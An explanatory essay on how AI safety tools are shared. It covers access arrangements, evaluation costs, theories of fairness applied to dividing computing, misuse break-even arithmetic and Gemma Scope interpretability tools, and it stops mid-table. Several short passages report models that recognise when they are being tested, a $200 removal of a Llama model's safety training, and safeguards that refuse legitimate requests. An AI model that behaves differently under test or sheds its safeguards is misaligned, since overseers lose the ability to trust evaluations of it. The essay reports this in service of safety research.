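# Equal access and total benefit in sharing AI safety tools

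## Safety tools and the ways they are shared

AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from artificial intelligence, including harm caused by people who misuse a system and by the system's own failures. Much of the work depends on tools, such as tests of what a model can do and instruments for examining its inner workings. Researchers also increasingly use AI models to look for weak points in software. A safety-relevant capability is any tool, test, method or model ability that people can use to find, measure or reduce harm, whether AI causes the harm or helps to address it.

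Whoever controls a safety tool has to decide who else may use it. That decision affects both the distribution of benefits and the total benefit, which is everyone's combined gain minus any harm done with the tool. Sometimes one decision improves both, as when a free tool helps a thousand universities and harms nobody. But if a laboratory publishes its test questions, developers may train their models on them, which would make the test less useful even though everyone has equal access to it.

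### What people share

An evaluation suite is a set of tasks for an AI model, together with the software that runs the model on them and scores the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated computer network called The Last Ones, which a model has to attack as an intruder would. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The owner of a suite can share the tasks, the scoring software, or just the scores.

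Researchers use interpretability methods to study how a model arrives at its output. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, and from the activity those numbers produce as it processes text, which researchers try to read. One use is to study models that can tell a test from real use, since their good behaviour in a test is weak evidence. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began analysing its models' internals to study this awareness, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey that drew on more than 100 experts. They add that such methods are still uncommon and that their value compared with ordinary testing is not yet established.

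General models can also be used for protective work. In July 2026 AISI described an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models, the most capable of the day, to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform, meaning incorrect settings that can let outsiders in. A model that finds these weaknesses for a platform's owner can also find them for an attacker, so misuse, meaning deliberate harm by someone with access, is a much bigger worry with general models than with a set of test questions.

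### From open access to none

Open access means that anyone may obtain a tool and nobody can recall it. Under managed access, the provider chooses the users, sets conditions and can withdraw the tool. A provider may also give outsiders no access at all. Bengio and colleagues describe seven steps along this range for AI models, which the table below condenses to six. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a purpose.

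| Arrangement | Example | Can the provider see use? | Can it refuse? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Flamingo | Only staff use it | Refuses all outsiders | Nothing to withdraw |
| Hosted app | Midjourney v7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API | Anthropic's Claude 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Yes, though a customer's version may lose safeguards | Yes | Yes |
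| Weights to download | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 | No, once users run their own copies | Only through licence terms | Only from hosting sites; copies survive |
| Weights, data and code to download | BLOOM | No | Only through licence terms, if any | Only from hosting sites; copies survive |

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer update safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for odd patterns of use or shut the model down, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove the model. Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined user will find a copy elsewhere.

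The steps sort models by what users receive, not by who the users are. A provider can offer the same API to everyone or only to a few chosen organisations. In 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to chosen organisations, and Zhang notes that the company withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. The depth of access also matters to outside testers. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and studies the outputs; white-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the model's internal activity. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for them.

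A company that withholds a model with dangerous skills gives defenders perhaps half a year before open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so withholding a model now gives defenders less time than it did then.

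Control also has disadvantages for users. A hosted model can change without notice, while someone who runs a private copy can keep the same version indefinitely and doesn't have to send sensitive data to anyone. This matters to scientists who need to repeat an experiment and to hospitals that handle patient records.

### Access as more than release

Those last points come from *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes release from access, two terms that people tend to use as synonyms. Release is whether a component of an AI system, such as the weights or training data, is available, and access is whether a given person can do anything with it. Irene Solaiman, who leads global policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the point more simply in a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025). Solaiman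 asked the audience how many had used a language model through a text box and how many had hosted one themselves in Python, and far fewer had hosted one.

Solaiman and colleagues break access into three parts, one of which is resourcing, meaning hardware and money. They calculated what it would take to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that anyone may download. At reduced numerical precision, it needs at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each. At early-2025 prices, that comes to $200,000 before servers, staff or electricity, and the figure at full precision is $300,000. Models have since grown. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Dugan, 2026, *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*), about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. At the same reduced precision, storing its weights alone would take about 35 of the same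 processors.

Technical usability covers the interface, the skill needed to run or adapt a model, the quality of the code, and whether the user's age or country qualifies. Utility is whether a tool suits its purpose. Language support is the clearest example. The documentation for Llama 3.1 listed eight languages, while DeepSeek v3's list included dozens, among them Amharic and Burmese. Interpretability researchers often need a model's weights, so a good interface is not enough for them.

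Solaiman and colleagues add scale to these. Anything that makes a system easier for honest people to use also makes it easier to misuse, and a provider that receives millions of requests a day will struggle to monitor them all, especially in languages its staff don't speak. Their example is the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. He had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, a closed product with a very simple interface. By the same logic, high running costs keep out some attackers as well as researchers.

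The framework is a very good checklist that a provider could use to see where a particular group of users will get stuck. But Solaiman and colleagues only list benefits and risks, and leave the weighing to whoever decides on release. Nobody could use the framework by itself to work out whether letting in another thousand users raises the total benefit.

Access to a safety tool is worth little without the skills, staff, money and computing needed to use it, which economists would call its complements. Less obvious complements include knowing that one may adapt the tool and being able to maintain it afterwards. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with weights, code, data and a permissive licence, hoping that local teachers and developers will adapt it. The speakers may never learn that they are allowed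 to download and change it, or local institutions may adapt it once and then lack the staff to keep it going. Reading the licence would not reveal either problem.

### A free test with a $9,500 bill

PaperBench is free to obtain but expensive to run. OpenAI published it to measure whether an AI agent (a model that acts over many steps, running code and using other software) can replicate machine-learning research. This is relevant to safety because the automation of AI research is one of the dangers companies watch for. The agent must reproduce 20 conference papers from scratch, and a second model then grades the work against 8,316 criteria. One full evaluation of one agent costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), including about $8,000 for the agent's own use of a model. Agents' results vary between runs, so a careful tester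 would repeat the evaluation, and eight runs cost more than $75,000.

Because many groups could not pay this, OpenAI made a version that costs roughly $4,200 and skips the step of running the agent's code. Other tests cost less. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars with a current frontier model. A pass over the version with images costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model, and development usually takes dozens of passes.

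In simple question-and-answer tests, testers can run a small sample of the questions and still get the same ranking of models, at a hundredth of the cost or less. For tests of agents, Hugging Face puts the best saving at a factor of two to three and a half. Unfortunately, these tests bear most directly on hacking and other dangerous abilities.

Spending less on testing also makes the results less accurate. When AISI raised the token budget for its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, its estimate of the longest task frontier models could reliably complete, measured by how long a human would need, rose from about 2 hours to 14. A tester who can only afford the smaller budget gets a lower estimate and may mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

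### Who the users are

AI companies build the frontier models, own many of the best safety tests and decide what outsiders can access. Outside testing before a model's release still depends on their goodwill, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Universities have skilled people but too little computing power. *The Price of Progress* (2025) links the cost of testing to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which can afford to test many models but publish only part of what they learn. Regulators and public institutes need measurements they can trust before they act, and Hugging Face lists safety institutes, academics and journalists among those whose testing is now limited more by money than by technique.

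Small organisations, such as a clinic, a town council or a software project with two volunteers, mostly want protection. A list of 40 flaws in their systems is of little use if nobody there can fix them.

Countries without large AI companies face all these difficulties at once. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They consider open weights critical for these regions to take part in AI development. The Llama calculation suggests that being able to download the weights won't be enough.

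### Why "open or closed" hides the question

Public debate about sharing AI usually comes down to whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model behind an interface. Llama 3.1 405B is open by that test, although few people could afford to run it. ChatGPT is closed, but anyone with a browser could use it. Mythos is also closed, and hardly anyone could use it. Whether a model is open or closed therefore doesn't show who benefits from it. It doesn't show the total benefit either, because both the benefits and the misuse depend on who can use the model.

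In the September 2026 proposal *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain object that the framing merges the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may have it, and they address the second. Their first tier, AI for Learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download anonymously. AI for Exploration serves researchers, developers and businesses, with registration, identity checks and usage records that become stricter as capability rises. Frontier AI goes only to vetted organisations, and its weights stay private so that the provider can still monitor, throttle, patch or retire the model, or revoke access to it.

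Regulating bodies would assign each system to a tier. They would score it from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record, and the highest score wins:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

A tutor that looks harmless but could act on its own for long periods would therefore move towards the top tier. Toh and Jain rely on evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply from published weights. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200, so a safety test of the original model is weak evidence about the altered copies.

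Their rule for how widely to share allows the broadest access that keeps expected risk under a set limit. The formula leaves out benefit, so two tools with the same risk would get the same breadth of access even if one could protect thousands of clinics and the other could protect nobody. Breadth is also a single number between 0 and 1, which doesn't distinguish a hundred banks from a hundred universities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), another tiered scheme, also starts from risk. It ties release to testable safety criteria and defers release where a model fails them.

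A model that is good at finding software flaws would almost certainly fall in Toh and Jain's top tier, where small organisations and poorer countries would find it hardest to pass the vetting. Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They think a generous middle tier, and a top tier that admits vetted researchers and auditors, would reduce this concentration but not eliminate it.

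## Measuring total benefit and how evenly it is spread

Toh and Jain's rule doesn't help a provider choose between two equally risky ways of sharing a tool, so the provider needs a way to rank outcomes by what people gain. Philosophers and economists have proposed several methods, which often rank the same outcomes differently.

Total benefit and equality can favor different choices even in a family with two children. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one who suffers from a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* assigned numbers to how well off each child would be. In the city, the healthy child would be at 20 and the other at 10. In the suburb, they would be at 25 and 9. The suburb has the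 higher total, 34 against 30, but the handicapped child does better in the city. Nagel thought the smaller benefit to that child was more urgent.

Parfit warned that figures for well-being look more precise than anyone's knowledge of it could be. The figures measure benefit, not money or computing, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits the person who gets it as much as a rise from 99 to 100 would.

### Four rankings

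Utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of benefits. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, defined the aim as the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain, added up across everyone. Because the sum can't rank two outcomes that divide the same total differently, he added equality as a tie-breaker. He expected ties to be common, because nobody can estimate happiness well enough to tell two close totals apart.

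Parfit's priority view holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." A utilitarian helps the badly off when they are the easiest to help, but a prioritarian also helps them when they are harder to help, up to a point that Parfit leaves to judgement. A person's priority depends on their own level of well-being, not on how they compare with others. Parfit likens this to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them.

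An egalitarian in Parfit's sense thinks it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. On that principle alone, a world where everyone is equally miserable is as good as one where everyone flourishes equally, so nearly all egalitarians care about the total too. They would prefer half the people at 199 and half at 200 to everyone at 150, because the gain is large and the inequality trivial. They would also prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200, although the second average is slightly higher. Parfit saw no principled way to set the balance in cases between these two.

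The last ranking looks only at whoever is worst off. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, accepts social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged, a rule called the difference principle. A fuller version breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, and so on upwards. Rawls meant the rule mainly for a society's basic institutions and measured people's prospects by an index of basic goods such as income, so applying it to a single safety tool goes beyond its main intended use.

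### Atkinson's formula

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson published a way to express as a number how much extra weight to give the worse off. According to a tribute to him (Aaberge 2017), the paper radically changed how economists measure inequality, though Kolm had put forward similar ideas in 1969.

Atkinson worked with incomes. An income of x counts for x^a/a, where a is a number below 1 that the analyst chooses, or for ln x if a is 0, as the World Bank book *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* sets out. A lower a gives less credit for an extra dollar that goes to somebody rich. The equally distributed equivalent is the income that, if everybody had it, would be worth as much as the actual distribution:

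$$x_{ede} = \left(\frac{x_1^a + x_2^a + \dots + x_n^a}{n}\right)^{1/a}$$

When a is 0, this becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the n incomes multiplied together). When a is 1, it becomes the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group in the same order as the sum does. As a falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest income, which is the figure that matters under the difference principle.

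Atkinson then measured inequality as the proportional gap between the average and this equivalent, as *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains:

$$I = 1 - \frac{x_{ede}}{\bar{x}}$$

If two people have incomes of 16 and 4 and a is 1/2, the equivalent is ((4 + 2)/2)² = 9. The average is 10, so I is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. Someone who accepts that value of a would give up a tenth of all income to have the rest divided equally.

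The formula can also be applied to benefits, which makes it one exact version of the priority view. Parfit distinguishes this view from the familiar point that a rich person gets less out of an extra dollar. That point is about resources and sometimes fails, whereas the priority view is a moral claim about benefits themselves, whatever their size. The extra weight on benefits to worse-off people can be considerable without deciding every case. For Nagel's children, the suburb still scores higher at a = 0, by 15.0 to 14.1, and the city moves slightly ahead only at about a = −1.

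### Dividing 21 units of computing

Suppose a national testing institute, a university group and a small clinic share 21 units of computing to run a safety tool. Each gains w√x from x units, where w is 4 for the institute, 2 for the university group and 1 for the clinic. The institute's w is highest because its engineers and data let it get more from each unit. The square root gives diminishing returns, so the institute gains 4 from its first unit and only about 1.7 from its second.

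In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth posed the general problem of finding the distribution of means that brings the greatest possible happiness. Here the solution is to keep moving units to whoever would gain most from the next one, until a little more computing is worth the same to all three. Its value per unit is w/(2√x), so x must be proportional to w². The table compares this division with three others.

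| Units (institute, university, clinic) | Gains | Total | Equivalent, a = 1/2 | Equivalent, a = 0 | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 4, 1 | 16, 4, 1 | **21** | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 10.4, 6.5, 4.1 | 12.9, 5.1, 2.0 | 20.0 | **5.9** | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 10.6, 5.3, 2.6 | 18.5 | 5.7 | **5.3** | 2.6 |
| 1, 4, 16 | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | **4** |

Each division scores highest on one of the measures. The second row gives each user units in proportion to w^(2/3), which follows from Atkinson's formula when a is 1/2. It doubles the clinic's gain and lowers the total by about 5%. Nobody can measure what a safety tool is worth to within 5%, so a follower of Sidgwick could not tell a total of 20 from one of 21 and would also choose the more even division.

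Equalizing gains reduces total benefit much more. The clinic gets 16 of the 21 units, and compared with an equal split its benefit rises by 1.4 while the combined benefit of the other two falls by 7.9. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected to Rawls on these grounds, arguing that his theory would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who happens to be well-to-do, healthy or talented.

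The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* discusses "mixed conceptions", a compromise in the literature on Rawls that guarantees everyone an adequate minimum and then maximises the total. Suppose the clinic must gain at least 2, which takes 4 units. If the others divide the remaining 17 units to maximise the sum, the total is about 20.4. This is slightly more than in the table's second row, and the clinic gains nearly as much. A committee can also explain a minimum more easily than an exponent.

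A trade-off is real when no available arrangement improves the distribution without lowering the total. Moving any unit away from the division 16, 4, 1 lowers the total, so the trade-off there is real if each user's gain has to stay with that user. If the institute could pass on part of its gain, for example by using its computing to check the clinic's systems, all three could in principle end up with 7 and the total would still be 21. Whether such transfers are possible matters more than the choice between a = 1/2 and a = 0.

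The example also treats the three users as equally well off beforehand. In practice, the user who gains least from a tool could be a rich bank with excellent defences. Parfit lists several kinds of people who might deserve priority, including those worse off over their whole lives and those worse off at the moment, but he doesn't include people who gain little from one tool. A provider that wants to favour the worse off has to look at each user's overall situation.

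### Levelling down

An easier way to make the gains equal is to cut everybody off, so that all three users gain nothing. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that this is in one respect better than gains of 16, 4 and 1, although it helps nobody. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. In its harshest form, half the population is blind and equality is achieved by blinding the other half. The US export order of June 2026 was a less extreme case of levelling down.

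Egalitarians can reply that they would never favour levelling down overall, because they also care about the sum. Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, since a theory can rank outcomes sensibly and still be wrong about what counts in an outcome's favour. Atkinson's formula gives separate figures for an outcome's overall value and its inequality. If the institute and the university lose everything above the clinic's gain of 1, the equivalent at a = 1/2 drops from 5.4 to 1, so the outcome is much worse, yet measured inequality falls from 0.22 to zero. An egalitarian counts that fall as a small good, while a prioritarian sees no good in it because nobody is better off.

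Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends egalitarianism against the levelling down objection. Temkin thinks the objection gets its force from an assumption, which the essay calls the Slogan, that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. As a counterexample, Temkin imagines two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than sinners, as they deserve. In the second, the saints fare just as well as before, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, but most people would find something wrong with it. If they are right, the Slogan is false, and inequality could be bad without being bad for anyone.

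Temkin adds that prioritarians have themselves abandoned the Slogan's spirit, since they think it better to give a benefit to a badly off person than an equal benefit to a well-off one. Temkin still wouldn't blind anybody: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

The afterlives make a good case against the Slogan, but the case rests on desert, and someone can believe in desert and still see nothing good in equal misery. Temkin concedes that the argument doesn't directly support equality. The dispute matters less for decisions about tools, since both sides agree that withdrawing a tool from everyone for the sake of equality is worse overall. A provider that withdraws one needs some other reason, such as preventing harm.

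### When copies are free

Unlike computing, a program doesn't run out when more people use it. Suppose a piece of software would be worth 16 to the institute, 4 to the university and 1 to the clinic, but only the institute has it. The total benefit is 16, and the other two users get nothing. If the institute publishes the software, it loses nothing, the total rises to 21, and the lowest gain rises from 0 to 1. Inequality also falls, from 0.67 to 0.22 on Atkinson's measure with a = 1/2, so here there is no trade-off between total benefit and equality.

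In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against licensing the development of powerful models, Howard (2023) builds on this feature of software and asks, "When all can benefit, why restrict value to a few?" Four conditions can give a reason to restrict it.

When a resource is scarce, one user's share leaves less for the others, as with the 21 units. Scarcity can return even when the tool is free, because somebody has to pay for the processors that run it, as with Llama 3.1 405B.

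Misuse turns some of the gains into harm, often to people who never had access.

Exposure is the loss of a test's accuracy once the people or models being tested know the questions. Each extra holder adds another chance of a leak. If each of a hundred holders has a 1% chance of letting the questions out, the chance that they stay secret is only 37%.

Weaker incentives can keep new tools from being built. Suppose a tool costs a company 10 to build and would earn it 16 if the company had it alone for a while, but only 8 if rivals could copy it on the first day. If sharing is compulsory from the start, the company won't build the tool and nobody gains. Rawls accepts that better prospects for entrepreneurs may make the economy more efficient and so help unskilled workers. But he requires someone to make that case, and he calls a scheme unjust if cutting the higher rewards would help those at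 the bottom. By that standard, the company could keep the tool to itself only for as long as it takes to justify the investment. If a government or foundation pays the 10, the company needs no head start.

Like these conditions, a lack of complements, such as staff and skills, leaves people without benefits, but it doesn't set one user against another. A clinic with nobody to run a free program gains nothing from it, but its useless copy takes nothing from the others. When computing is scarce, adding complements can reduce the conflict. If a trained engineer raised the clinic's w from 1 to 2, the division with the highest total benefit would become 14, 3.5 and 3.5 units. The total benefit would rise from 21 to about 22.4, and the clinic's benefit would be 3.7, more than it gets from an equal split without the engineer. The institute and the university would lose about 1.3 between them, and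 the engineer's pay has to come out of the total. Hiring may still do more for the clinic than any reallocation of computing.

### The break-even for misuse

Admitting one more user brings an expected benefit b. There is also a chance p that the user does harm H with the tool. The total rises only if b is greater than pH, which gives

$$p < \frac{b}{H}$$

Suppose access to a tool that finds software flaws is worth $10,000 to a clinic and $1 million to a bank, and an attacker with the same tool would do $10 million of damage. A provider that cares only about total benefit should then give the clinic access only if the chance of misuse through its account is below one in a thousand, and the bank access only if its chance of misuse is below one in ten. The provider will therefore be much stricter with the clinic, even if the two are equally honest.

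A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, so the clinic's benefit would count for more and the test would be easier to pass. But the victims of misuse may also be badly off, and if their losses get the same extra weight, the two adjustments cancel out. The extra weight therefore favours admitting small users only when the likely victims are better off than those users.

H should include only the harm that access adds. An attacker who could do the same damage with a freely available model gains nothing from access to a restricted one. So H for a restricted hacking model shrinks as open-weight models catch up with it.

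With open access, the provider can't judge applicants one at a time, so p is the average over everyone who uses the tool. H is also larger, because the provider can't revoke anyone's access after the first incident. If a million users gain $100 each, the total benefit is $100 million. Opening the tool is still worthwhile if one of them does $50 million of damage, but not if one does $500 million. The share of malicious users is one in a million in both cases, so the decision depends on the size of the worst plausible harm, which is usually the number people know least about.

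### Whose effort counts

So far we have treated each user's gain as the user's own. But much safety work benefits people who took no part in it, and then it matters how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules. Under the first, which economists had usually assumed, a community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest contribution, as when anyone might win a single prize for everyone. Under the weakest-link rule, it gets the smallest, as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

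Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the rules to computer systems and illustrated them with a city under attack. The city's safety might depend on the total work its builders put into one wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. Most safety work mixes these rules. Fault reports from many testers roughly add up. Finding a flaw in a widely used program is closer to best-shot, because one discovery and one published fix can protect everyone. Keeping test questions secret is weakest-link, because one careless holder can leak them.

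The rules give very different results for the 21 units. In the table below, each user's earlier gain stands for the safety work it does, and each column shows what the whole community gets if the work combines by one of the rules.

| Units (institute, university, clinic) | Sum of efforts | Best effort | Weakest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 0, 0 | 18.3 | **18.3** | 0 |
| 16, 4, 1 | **21** | 16 | 1 |
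| 7, 7, 7 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| 1, 4, 16 | 12 | 4 | **4** |

If only the best effort counts, the institute should have all the computing. The clinic is better off without any, as long as the institute shares what it finds, because equal access to the tool would leave everyone with 10.6 instead of 18.3. People need equal access to the result instead. If the weakest effort counts, the clinic should get the most computing. The division that raises the lowest contribution then also gives the highest total, so evenness and total benefit don't conflict.

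Left to themselves, people contribute too little to shared goods because they benefit from others' work anyway. Hirshleifer found this problem milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, because a shirker lowers the level for everybody, including the shirker. The problem was worse under the best-shot rule, where each person can hope that somebody else will do the work. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part. *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods* (1989) tested the theory in the laboratory. When participants chose one after another, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When they chose at the same time, they got only part of the way to the ideal.

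Varian worked out whose effort determines a system's reliability. Where efforts add up, it is the person with the most to gain relative to cost, and everyone else free-rides. In a weakest-link system, it is the person with the least to gain relative to cost, because nobody has reason to do more than that person does. Adding people whose costs vary therefore makes the first kind of system more reliable, because someone with low costs is likely to join, and the second kind less reliable, because someone with high costs is likely to join. This gives a provider reason to have many users where their work adds up and few where each one has to keep a secret.

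Real cases fall between the ordinary sum and the weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985) described a range of rules that rank contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight. Equal weights produce the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest link. A provider needs some idea of which end of the range its tool is near, but not the exact weights.

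### Power over other people

None of these rankings directly measures how people stand in relation to one another. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that these relations are the main point of equality, and that in a society of equals nobody dominates anybody else. On that view, managed access could be wrong even if everyone gained from it, because a clinic that depends on a provider's permission has reason to keep the provider happy, even if the provider never refuses.

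Parfit counts being in someone else's power among the bad effects of inequality, which would make it a harm to subtract from the total benefit. Rawls treats a similar complaint as separate from harms and benefits. He writes that if some jobs and offices were closed to certain groups, the people kept out "would be right in feeling unjustly treated" even if the arrangement made them better off.

Howard applies the worry about power to AI. A powerful model is a general-purpose device like a computer, so nobody can guarantee that it will do no harm. A company that has to guarantee safety will therefore give the public only a narrow service and keep the full model for its own staff, who can adapt it, study it and use it to build the next one. Everybody who wants power then has a reason to get the full model. Some will steal it, and others can afford to train their own. Howard put the cost of training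 at about $100 million in 2023, well within the budget of any company on the Fortune Global 2000. Restriction would leave the strongest models with people who are rich or ruthless enough to get them, and Howard fears that this gap would end in violence or subjection. Howard would rather regulate risky uses and make companies disclose them than restrict the models.

The concern is serious, and adding up this year's benefits won't reveal it. But publishing the full model closes only part of the gap. The large companies have the most processors and engineers, so they would gain the most from a published model, just as the institute gets 16 from the free program and the clinic gets 1. Open access also gives power to attackers. If a tool lets strangers into a clinic's records, they gain power over the clinic, which is as objectionable on Anderson's view as dependence on a provider.

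Howard answers that most people aren't bad and that many defenders working together would protect society better than a few. But even if 999 of every thousand users are honest, sharing a tool does more harm than good if the remaining one does more than a thousand times as much harm as each honest user does good. Whether having many defenders protects society better depends on the tool. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower cost relative to what is at stake. Otherwise, the defender has to make the maximum effort. A tool that halves both sides' costs doesn't change which side has the advantage, so sharing it widely favours defence only if it cuts defenders' costs by a larger proportion than attackers'.

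A provider could address part of the complaint about power more easily by publishing its criteria, giving reasons when it refuses someone, and letting an outside body hear appeals. The clinic would then depend on rules it can read instead of on the company's goodwill. Insiders who hold the full model would still have an advantage, which only outside scrutiny of the company itself could limit.

### Tools for good-faith users

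The opposite argument is that developers should make a tool safe in the hands of people who mean well and keep it away from everyone else, roughly as governments already do with nuclear and biological technology. The safeguards needed to make a model safe for any user may cause it to refuse legitimate requests or behave unpredictably, which makes it less useful to honest users. On this view, it is better for fewer people to have a more useful tool, especially since research can advance without public access to it.

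Suppose that safeguards halve the value of the free program, so that a version safe enough for everyone gives gains of 8, 2 and 0.5, a total of 10.5. The full version, open only to the institute, gives 16. The restricted version has the higher total, but the safeguarded one is better for the clinic, which gains least. The provider could also offer both, giving the full version to vetted users and the safeguarded one to everyone else. The gains are then 16, 2 and 0.5, a total of 18.5, which is higher than under either plan alone, and the clinic gains as much as it would if everyone had the safeguarded version. The provider has to choose between a good tool for a few and a weak one for all only if it can't afford to maintain two versions, or if even the weak one is too dangerous to release.

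The argument also needs a way to recognise good faith, but a vetting office can see only documents and track records. Suppose a thousand people apply, ten of them attackers. Each honest user would gain $10,000 and each attacker would do $2 million of damage. Admitting everyone would produce a net loss of about $10 million. A check that stops nine of the ten attackers and wrongly refuses a fifth of the honest applicants would produce a net gain of about $5.9 million, so it is clearly worthwhile by total benefit. It would also refuse 198 honest people. That might be tolerable if they were a random fifth, but applicants without a legal department, a well-known employer or a government that the provider trusts are the most likely to fail.

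## Free interpretability tools: Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope is a collection of free tools for examining the inner workings of Gemma, a family of language models whose weights Google publishes. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, released the first set in July 2024 and a second, much larger one in December 2025. Gemma Scope is one of the closest real cases to the free program in the earlier example, because one person's download leaves no less for anyone else. But the tools were expensive to build, and researchers have since come to doubt how much they can do. Some people also think this kind of research shouldn't always be public.

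### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes a text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model with roughly 2 billion parameters, the list has 2,304 numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the first set, explains that neurons, the single units of the network, respond to many unrelated things rather than to one concept each, as researchers had once hoped. A popular hypothesis called superposition is that a model has many more concepts than neurons and stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

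Any one token involves only a few of these concepts. A model needs the concept of relativity to answer a question about Einstein, but probably not to write about omelettes. A sparse autoencoder exploits this by describing each activation as a mixture of a few ingredients, called features. Its first half, the encoder, turns the activation x into a much longer list f, which gives the strength of every feature:

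$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The second half, the decoder, uses those strengths to rebuild the activation as closely as it can:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Training sets the numbers in W and b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. The function σ keeps most strengths at zero. Gemma Scope uses a version called JumpReLU, which leaves a value alone if it is above that feature's threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. During training, the autoencoder tries to make this loss as small as possible:

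$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by a penalty λ, so a higher λ gives shorter descriptions that fit less well.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation is exactly 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, and also exactly 5 of the third. With λ = 1, the loss is 2 for the two-feature description and 1 for the one-feature description, so training favours the latter. If the encoder uses the same directions, it gives the three features raw values of 3, 4 and 5, and a threshold of 4.5 keeps only the third. The autoencoders in Gemma Scope are much bigger, with between about 16,000 and a million features, and the second set is designed to have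 10 to 150 active at a time.

The autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts, so researchers work out a feature's meaning afterwards by collecting passages where it is active. One feature in the first set responds to idioms such as "knock their socks off". Because there are millions of features, researchers usually have another language model write the descriptions.

The second set relies heavily on a related tool, the transcoder. It takes the input to one of the model's processing steps and uses a few active features to predict the output. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in later ones.

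### What Google released

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | July 2024 | December 2025 |
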